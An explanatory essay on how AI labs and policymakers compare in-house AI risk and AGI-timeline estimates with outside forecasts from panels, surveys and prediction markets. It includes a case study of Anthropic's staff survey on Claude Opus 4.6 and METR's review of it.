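# How AI labs and policymakers should weigh in-house risk estimates against outside forecasts

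## In-house estimates and outside aggregates: how each is made

AI companies and government agencies make plans that depend on forecasts of when AI systems will reach dangerous capabilities and how much harm those systems might do. An *in-house estimate* is a forecast or risk judgement made inside the organisation that must act on it. An *outside aggregate* is a single number that summarises the forecasts of many people outside that organisation, collected through a crowd platform, market or survey. The two often disagree, and decision-makers then have to choose how much weight to give each.

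In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI lab Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no humans involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). By this he meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. In the same weeks the Forecasting Research Institute was questioning its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities (0.8 × 0.25) gives the panel's chance of AGI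 by 2039 as roughly 20%.

These are different events, since an AI might automate AI research and still be bad at accounting. But it would be odd to expect AI to be building its own successors in 2028 and also expect the rest of office work to take another two decades to automate.

An official drafting safety rules has to plan around one of these forecasts or some mixture of them, and so does a lab's management when it decides how many people to move onto security before the next model. If the official plans for 2050 and Clark is right, the rules will arrive long after the systems they were meant for. Planning for 2028 when the panel is right would use up government money and goodwill on a distant danger, and may hold back useful products. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND,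 that some lab leaders expect AGI within one to four years. If those leaders are right, governments would have to do much of their preparation in far less time, or AGI would arrive before they had finished.

### What a lab's own estimate consists of

Clark's 60% forecast is a statement by a leader, the loosest form of in-house estimate. It is a personal view based on public information, not on tests of Anthropic's unreleased models. A reader could easily think otherwise, because Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the forecast next to the company's talk of "early signs" that AI is building itself.

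Company targets can also be mistaken for forecasts. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met it by its own metrics. OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, with no probability attached.

A staff survey is more systematic. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The model had already reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central issue was whether the model could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. People who work with a model daily know things about it that outsiders can't. Still, with 16 respondents, one changed answer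 moves the result by about six percentage points. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Labs also publish judgements based on model tests when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests in chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The company concluded overall that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose "very low" alignment risk. Such a judgement may be well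 founded, but it is hard to compare with a panel's estimate of 2% because nobody has said what range of probabilities "very low" covers.

A quantitative risk model would supply the missing number. An analyst splits the path to harm into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates. Suppose 200 groups a year would attempt a certain kind of cyberattack, 10% of them could get past an AI model's misuse filters, and the AI's help would raise their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The AI would then add 200 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.4 successful attacks a year, or two every five years. This method lets critics see which input to dispute, but real inputs may be little more reliable than the invented ones here. If only 1% of the groups could get past the filters, the result would fall tenfold.

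### How many forecasts become one number

Metaculus is a website where anyone who registers can forecast. A question may attract a few dozen forecasters or well over a thousand, and they can revise their forecasts for as long as it stays open. The site's headline figure is usually a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Most participants earn only points and a place in the rankings, though some tournaments pay prizes. In *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, an interview by the Federation of American Scientists, Schoenegger describes a tension in public tournaments between helping other forecasters and beating them. A forecast attributed to Metaculus may instead come from a small group of paid professionals, whom the site rewards for sharing information and writing out their reasoning. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026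 Results*, reports on a team of ten of them.

In a prediction market, the aggregate is a price. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 40 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% sells. The price settles when neither side wants to trade further, and people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

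That reading is only approximate. Traders with more money move the price more, and fees discourage traders from correcting small errors. A long wait for the payout can also lower the price, which is a problem for AI questions. If savings earn 4% a year and the contract pays out in four years, a 40% chance of $1 is worth about 34 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

Prediction markets update with every trade. Nobody recruits the traders, who take part for profit, and that incentive became large in 2026. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the markets growing from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry. Alexander also met a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months, so some of the traders behind a price are now software. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026)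 complains that markets and Metaculus offer only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that people game the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened.

The research group AI Impacts surveys specialists. Its 2023 survey gathered answers from 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences, up from 738 the year before. Each researcher answers once per round and may never hear how the forecast turned out. Any payment for taking part did not depend on accuracy. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability rises year by year, then averages the curves. The headline forecast is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

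LEAP is the most elaborate of these efforts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also includes 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute sends out five or six questions roughly once a month. Experts get $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters get $1,000, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

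To recruit experts, the institute compiled lists of top-cited authors, contributors to leading models, economists and think-tank staff, about 4,000 people in all, and let those it invited recommend others. Fewer than one in ten of the people on the lists joined. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some answers more weight than others, and found that the results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting cannot recover the views of any lab employees who declined because they knew something they could not share.

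How forecasters are recruited can strongly affect the result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a yearly survey that anyone can take, and its aggregate is the median of each person's median. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. AI Impacts got 2047 and LEAP got 2050. Different definitions and survey dates explain part of that gap, but an open survey about AI progress will naturally attract people who already expect a lot of it.

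The newest aggregates combine forecasts from AI models instead of people. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard that reports the median answer of four leading AI models. At launch, two of the models came from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, so the dashboard's view of those companies was not fully independent of them.

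### Medians, means and what they hide

Suppose five people estimate the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, while the mean is 11.3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the highest answer. If that person had said 90% instead, the mean would be 19.3% and the median would still be 1%. Gaps this large are common when most answers are near zero and a few are much higher, as is usually the case with estimates of AI catastrophe.

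A median keeps one eccentric answer or typing error from distorting the result. It also discards an outlier's view almost entirely, which is a mistake if the outlier is the only respondent with access to an unreleased model. When the question asks for a date, a mean can't be calculated if even one respondent answers "never". LEAP normally reports medians, but it uses means when people divide 100% among several scenarios, since medians may not add up to 100%.

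Either way, a single number doesn't show the spread. LEAP's median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter 30% or more. Across LEAP's questions, experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for about as much of the total variation as disagreement between experts did.

### Calibration and the Brier score

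A single outcome almost never proves a probability forecast wrong, because events given, say, a 30% chance still happen fairly often. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions. The first thing to check is *calibration*, which means checking, for example, whether about 30% of the events the forecaster gave a 30% chance happened.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose there are ten questions, and the event happens on three of them. Forecaster A says 30% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those three questions from the other seven. Forecaster B distinguishes them better, saying 80% on four questions, including the three where the event happens, and 5% on the other six.

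The *Brier score* captures the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better.

- A: three gaps of 0.7 and seven of 0.3, so (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.
- B: three gaps of 0.2, one of 0.8 and six of 0.05, so (3 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 6 × 0.0025) / 10 = 0.0775.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Most of B's penalty comes from the single confident miss, because squaring punishes large errors heavily.

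The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. LEAP uses proper rules to award its accuracy prizes, whereas a chief executive who gives an estimate in an interview faces no such penalty.

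### Which forecasts can be scored soon

All of this depends on having outcomes, and AI forecasts differ enormously in how quickly they produce them.

Benchmark scores are the quickest to produce. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and someone runs each new model on it within days. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a new model had beaten the median expert's forecast for the whole of 2026.

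Forecasts of when a threshold will be crossed can be scored nearly as quickly, if the threshold is close and somebody measures it. LEAP has asked when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, and the median expert's answer was 2030. METR regularly publishes that measurement. Forecasts about thresholds in labs' safety policies are harder to score, because the lab usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed one.

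Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may take decades to settle, and then only if people agree on whether it has arrived. LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists say it has. This makes the question scoreable but turns it into a forecast of what future panellists will say. A blogger, titotal, argued that respondents to a similar LEAP question about the pace of progress had probably misread it for this reason. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stood.

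Probabilities of catastrophe are the hardest forecasts to judge by their outcomes. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI will directly cause an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2050 at 2%. The four AI models on the institute's dashboard gave a median of 6%. The institute paraphrases Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but even a resolved forecast of catastrophe would help very little. If 2050 passes without a catastrophe, forecasts of 2%, 6% and 25% would earn Brier scores of 0.0004, 0.0036 and 0.0625, all of which would look excellent.

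## Making the two numbers answer the same question

An in-house estimate and an outside aggregate can conflict only if they are about the same thing, and often they aren't. Even answers from a single survey can look irreconcilable when the questions differ. In October 2023 AI Impacts asked one random group of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked another group the same about every occupation. The first group's forecast reached 50% in 2047 and the second group's in 2116. Because the groups were chosen at random, the gap can't be explained by hype at a lab or ignorance outside it, which people would have blamed if a lab had said 2047 and an outside panel 2116.

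Before weighing two numbers, it helps to write down six things about each:

1. Event: what exactly has to happen?
2. Resolution criteria: who decides whether it has happened, and on what evidence?
3. Date of the forecast: which AI models had the forecasters seen when they answered?
4. Condition: does the number assume something else first? A forecast of epidemics, for example, might assume that AI has already reached a certain level of skill in biology.
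5. Population asked: who answered, and how did the organisers choose them?
6. Form of answer: is it a probability by a given year, a year for a given probability, or a share of people? If it is an average, is it a mean or a median?

When two entries differ, an analyst can sometimes convert one number to match the other. If not, the analyst should note beside the numbers that the mismatch is a possible cause of the gap.

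### What forecasters mean by AGI

The event being forecast is the hardest part to match, because "AGI" has no agreed meaning. In LEAP's question, the Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial AI system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. An AI that outdid lawyers, programmers and accountants but not air traffic controllers would not qualify. A footnote to the institute's announcement instead requires AI to beat "the top human performance", a much higher bar than the 90th percentile, on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

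AI Impacts avoids the term "AGI". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, instead gives forecasts for two events. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), forecast for 2047, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour", forecast for 2116, means the same for every occupation. Both are stricter than LEAP's AGI in that they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP allows five times the cost. But they only require that someone could build such machines, not that anyone sells them. The AI Futures Project also uses the initials HLMI, but only for cognitive tasks, so its median of 2030 is for an easier event.

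Metaculus has two questions that people can easily confuse. One, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median forecast of May 2027 in July 2025. The other omits the word "weakly", and a copy of it on Longterm Wiki showed an estimate, as of February 2026, of April 2033. To count for this second question, a system must meet several criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine using text, images and audio.

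Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market that uses the same criteria, and in April 2026 it showed an expected year of 2036. The three-year difference from Metaculus may be partly because Manifold reports a mean and Metaculus a median, and very late dates affect a mean far more than a median.

Company leaders use their own definitions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later.

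Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI by about 2028 or 2029. This sounds like Legg's forecast, but Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. His definition is closer to Legg's full AGI, which would arrive in roughly 2031 to 2034 by Legg's figures.

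| Forecast | What has to happen | When forecasters answered | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AGI | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at up to five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, general AI | AI passes a set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | February 2026 | April 2033 |
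| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 2047, if science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | AI handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Late 2025 | 2028 |

Narrower milestones need the same care. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), for instance, defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Without that definition, a reader could take the term to mean a program that writes code.

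Even with a definition, somebody has to decide whether a system meets it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. On Metaculus, a credible statement by a system's developers can settle the question, but only if they say that the system meets the listed criteria. A direct demonstration or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can also settle it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a forecast that depends on Bostrom's standards as well as on progress in AI.

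### Converting LEAP's forecast

LEAP's median of 2050 needs converting before anyone compares it with a lab's forecast, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gave roughly 20% by 2039. The same step gives the chances by 2050 and by 2065, the year by which the median expert put the conditional chance at 75%:

- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
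- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The panel therefore puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. A lab that forecasts a 50% chance by some year should compare its date with 2057. If the lab gives a probability for 2030, it can infer from these figures only that the panel's probability is below 20%. A more exact number would require the panellists' own answers.

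Multiplying medians is also only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%. For the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes before 2100, their answers are 10%, 25% and 50%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. The true median depends on who said what:

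| Chance before 2100 | If so, chance by 2039 (first case) | Overall | If so, chance by 2039 (second case) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 25% | 23.8% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 25% | 7.5% | 10% | 3% |
| Median | | 9.5% | | 23.8% |

The shortcut gives exactly the right answer if the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems plausible for a real panel, but anyone with the individual responses should multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

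With the condition removed, we can estimate how much of the gap between Legg and the panel comes from definitions. LEAP's AGI is harder to reach than Legg's minimal AGI but probably easier than his full AGI, since a 90th-percentile professional need not be able to develop new scientific theories. On Legg's figures, LEAP's AGI would then have at least about an even chance of arriving by 2034. The panel gives it a 20% chance by 2039. This comparison is rough, partly because Legg's definition has no cost limit, but most of the disagreement remains after accounting for definitions.

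The mismatch with AI Impacts gets worse after conversion. Its forecasters' date for HLMI is 2047, about ten years earlier than LEAP's date of about 2057. HLMI's date should be the later one, because HLMI is in most respects the harder event and its forecasters answered more than two years earlier, when AI was much weaker.

### How wording moves the answer

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet in all three AI Impacts surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023) the forecasts for jobs were more than sixty years later than those for tasks. Some of this gap may come from how the questions were put. Grace and colleagues don't know why it occurs, but they point to two differences. Only the HLMI group, which was asked about tasks, was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other group was asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers,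 and then asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, before being asked about all occupations. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may make full automation seem further off. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, even though they were told not to.

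The answer format also had a large effect. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for the probability of HLMI by each. It gave the other half fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. The 50% point was about 2057 in the first format and about 2040 in the second. The familiar 2047 forecast combines the two with equal weight, since nobody knows which is more accurate. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

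Leaders' forecasts come in both formats. Clark named a year and gave a probability, while Hassabis gave a range of years. Where possible, an analyst should compare each with the half of the survey that used the same format.

Forecasts seem to change less between surveys when the questions are narrow. When AI Impacts repeated 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry, in 2023, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, while the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. So a lab and a panel that can't agree on AGI may make more progress if each forecasts a few concrete tasks.

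Forecasts can also depend on who is asked, but not always. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post for the LEAP panel, reports hardly any differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. A lab therefore has little reason to dismiss the LEAP panel because it includes economists.

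### The dispute over LEAP's "rapid progress" question

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. Experts on average answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the launch post at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

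titotal's objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

The share a panellist predicts is also a poor guide to how likely they think rapid progress is. Suppose one panellist gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Their expected share is 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 15 = 43%. A second panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance but has less faith in the panel, and expects 75% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 35% if it doesn't. Their expected share is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 35 = 43%. The two would submit the same answer, although the first thinks rapid progress is twice as likely.

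As titotal noted, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP's rule penalises the square of the error, so the first panellist's best answer is 43%. If the penalty were proportional to the error, the best answer would be 15%, the share in the more likely case. Few people taking a long survey will work this out, and titotal reported that one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted to misreading the question.

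The institute corrected the launch post, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal accepted that asking about votes makes the forecasts scoreable, but wanted the institute to ask for the plain probability as well. That would lengthen the survey slightly and remove most of the ambiguity.

The 2026 AGI question also depends on a vote, but it avoids the worst of this problem because the institute asked how likely a majority was, not how large it would be. But if panellists expect their colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI has arrived, they will give later dates than they expect for AGI itself. The institute plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so unless it extends the panel, a vote in 2050 is hypothetical.

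### Forecasts older than the latest models

An aggregate forecast can go out of date before its organisers publish it. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the record available to panellists who had answered in April.

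The best way to update an old forecast is to ask the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute had panellists rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then asked them again. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Forecasts about society may therefore stay usable for months, while forecasts of test results can become outdated in weeks.

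If the panel can't answer again, an AI forecaster may help to estimate what the panel would say now. In November 2026 Alexander wrote that these systems equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Suppose an AI gave an event a 10% chance on the day the panel gave it 20%, and the AI now gives it 20%. The AI's odds have increased from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the panel's odds of 1:4 by the same factor gives 2.25:4, or 36%. The AI's earlier forecast must have been made at the time, because a model trained on later events can't reliably ignore them. Alexander also regards conditional forecasts as an open problem, so asking the AI for an unconditional probability is safer. The result is still a guess about the panel, and anyone who reports it should also give the panel's original 20%.

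Without a new survey or an adjustment of this kind, an outside forecast should be reported with its date and the name of the strongest model available at the time. For instance, the superforecasters' 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 dates from 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Old forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too slow. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their timelines in recent years. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. This pattern is a reason to suspect that the date an old forecast predicts is too late, but not to move it earlier by an arbitrary number of years.

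## Checking how an in-house estimate was made

Lab employees have seen different evidence from the forecasters behind an outside aggregate, even when both groups answer the same question on the same day. Employees use models that nobody outside has tried, know what the company plans to train next, and see how much of their colleagues' work AI already does. This *private information*, meaning evidence that one party has and the others lack, is the best reason to give a lab's estimate extra weight.

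With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, this head start lasted about ten weeks. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. METR's measurement, which nearly matched what the LEAP experts expected for the end of the year, came out on 8 May.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and data generation and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's best model at the time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead on an index of general capability, though Mowshowitz suspects this understates the lead. Model 2 led by much more on a test built from Anthropic's own research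 problems.

A lead of a few weeks or months matters a great deal for a forecast about the end of this year, but it can't explain why one forecaster says 2028 and another says 2050. To justify a gap that large with private information, a lab would need to know something about the coming years, such as that a training method will keep improving as the lab spends more on it.

Insiders may also know why a model improved. Mythos Preview improved faster than the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. Outsiders saw the scores but couldn't check that explanation. The cause matters because a one-off improvement is weak evidence about next year's progress, while AI that helps to build better AI could make progress faster each year.

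Labs can shrink this gap by publishing more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. With those figures, outside forecasters have less reason to defer to people inside the lab.

### What can distort an insider's judgement

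Commercial interest can bias a lab's estimates in different directions. A lab raising money gains if investors believe that its models will soon do the work of researchers. When the same lab decides whether to release a model, it gains if the model falls below the level at which its own policy requires costly safeguards. An employee could therefore lean toward an early date for AGI and a low estimate of the current model's danger, without being dishonest about either.

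Lab staff are also a self-selected group. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason than others to join an AI company, and employees who come to think the work is too dangerous may leave. Those who stay may own shares in the company, and they have friends who built the model under review. Similar loyalty appears outside AI, where employees trading in their companies' internal prediction markets have tended to be optimistic about their employers.

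Estimates made for a release decision also face a deadline. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, technical teams tested the model and a separate internal team criticised their findings. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, and its chief executive made the final decision. The internal critics are a real check, but a chief executive has a business to run, and a finding that the model had crossed a threshold would have meant more work before or after the launch.

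Because these pressures push estimates in different directions, no standard discount will correct for them. An analyst has to look at how the company produced each estimate.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's judgement on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is among the best documented in-house judgements. Under the company's policy at the time, a model crossed a threshold once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic then had to make a detailed case that it had identified the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

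Anthropic had planned to rule this ability out with tests, using score thresholds it had fixed in advance. Opus 4.6 beat most of them. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster with an experimental set-up. The threshold was 300 times, equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. On a suite of research tasks it scored 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.60. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tests to rule the ability out, though the results didn't show that the model could do a researcher's job.

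That left the staff survey, for which Anthropic had set no threshold in advance. Anthropic asked the 16 technical employees whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company reported afterwards that all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 out of 16.

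In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged the uncertainty, calling the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it decided to write the detailed safety case anyway. Anthropic sounded firmer in its February *Risk Report* (2026), where it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", though it conceded that the model's limits were getting harder to demonstrate.

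### METR's review

METR began a formal review of that section in March and published its findings in May as *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most serious problem it described was the choice of answers. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. If all 16 had believed that the model had a 40% chance of qualifying, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought it met the threshold.

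The count was also wrong. One of the five employees whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. According to METR, it would be more accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct this and another small error.

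METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards lower answers. Anthropic told respondents at the top of the form that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out" the next safety level. It placed the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Anthropic also followed up only the high answers, which can distort the result even if every conversation is fair. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Suppose 12 of 16 employees think a model can't do the job and four think it can, and each has a one-in-four chance of misreading the question and ticking the wrong answer. On average, three of the 12 tick "likely" by mistake and one of the four ticks "unlikely", which gives a raw count of six "likely" and ten "unlikely".

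The company then talks to the six and corrects the three mistakes. That leaves three "likely" answers when there should be four, because nobody spoke to the employee who made the opposite mistake. In this example the follow-up brings the count closer to the truth, but the remaining error makes the model look less capable than it is. Talking to all 16 employees would remove that error.

METR disputed the reasoning as well as the survey. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that this alone could speed up progress enormously. It also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though METR thought the assumption was probably right.

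METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible claims, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field. With only the original report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

A conclusion can be right even when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model could do the job, and then nobody in the survey says it could. That result is 90% likely if the model can't do the job. If it can, the coarse answers and one-sided follow-up might still produce the same result 30% of the time. The result therefore divides the odds by three, which lowers the chance to about 1.7%. A better survey, which would produce the same result only 3% of the time if the model could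 do the job, would lower the chance to about 0.2%.

The outside evidence also came too late to inform Anthropic's decision to release the model in February. The months of uneventful public use that reassured METR in the spring followed that release.

METR recommended several changes to the survey:

- Add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage.
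- Ask more people, and report what access each had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule something out.
- Report other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on AI research.

Asking more people is feasible. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

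### Can people judge how much AI helps them?

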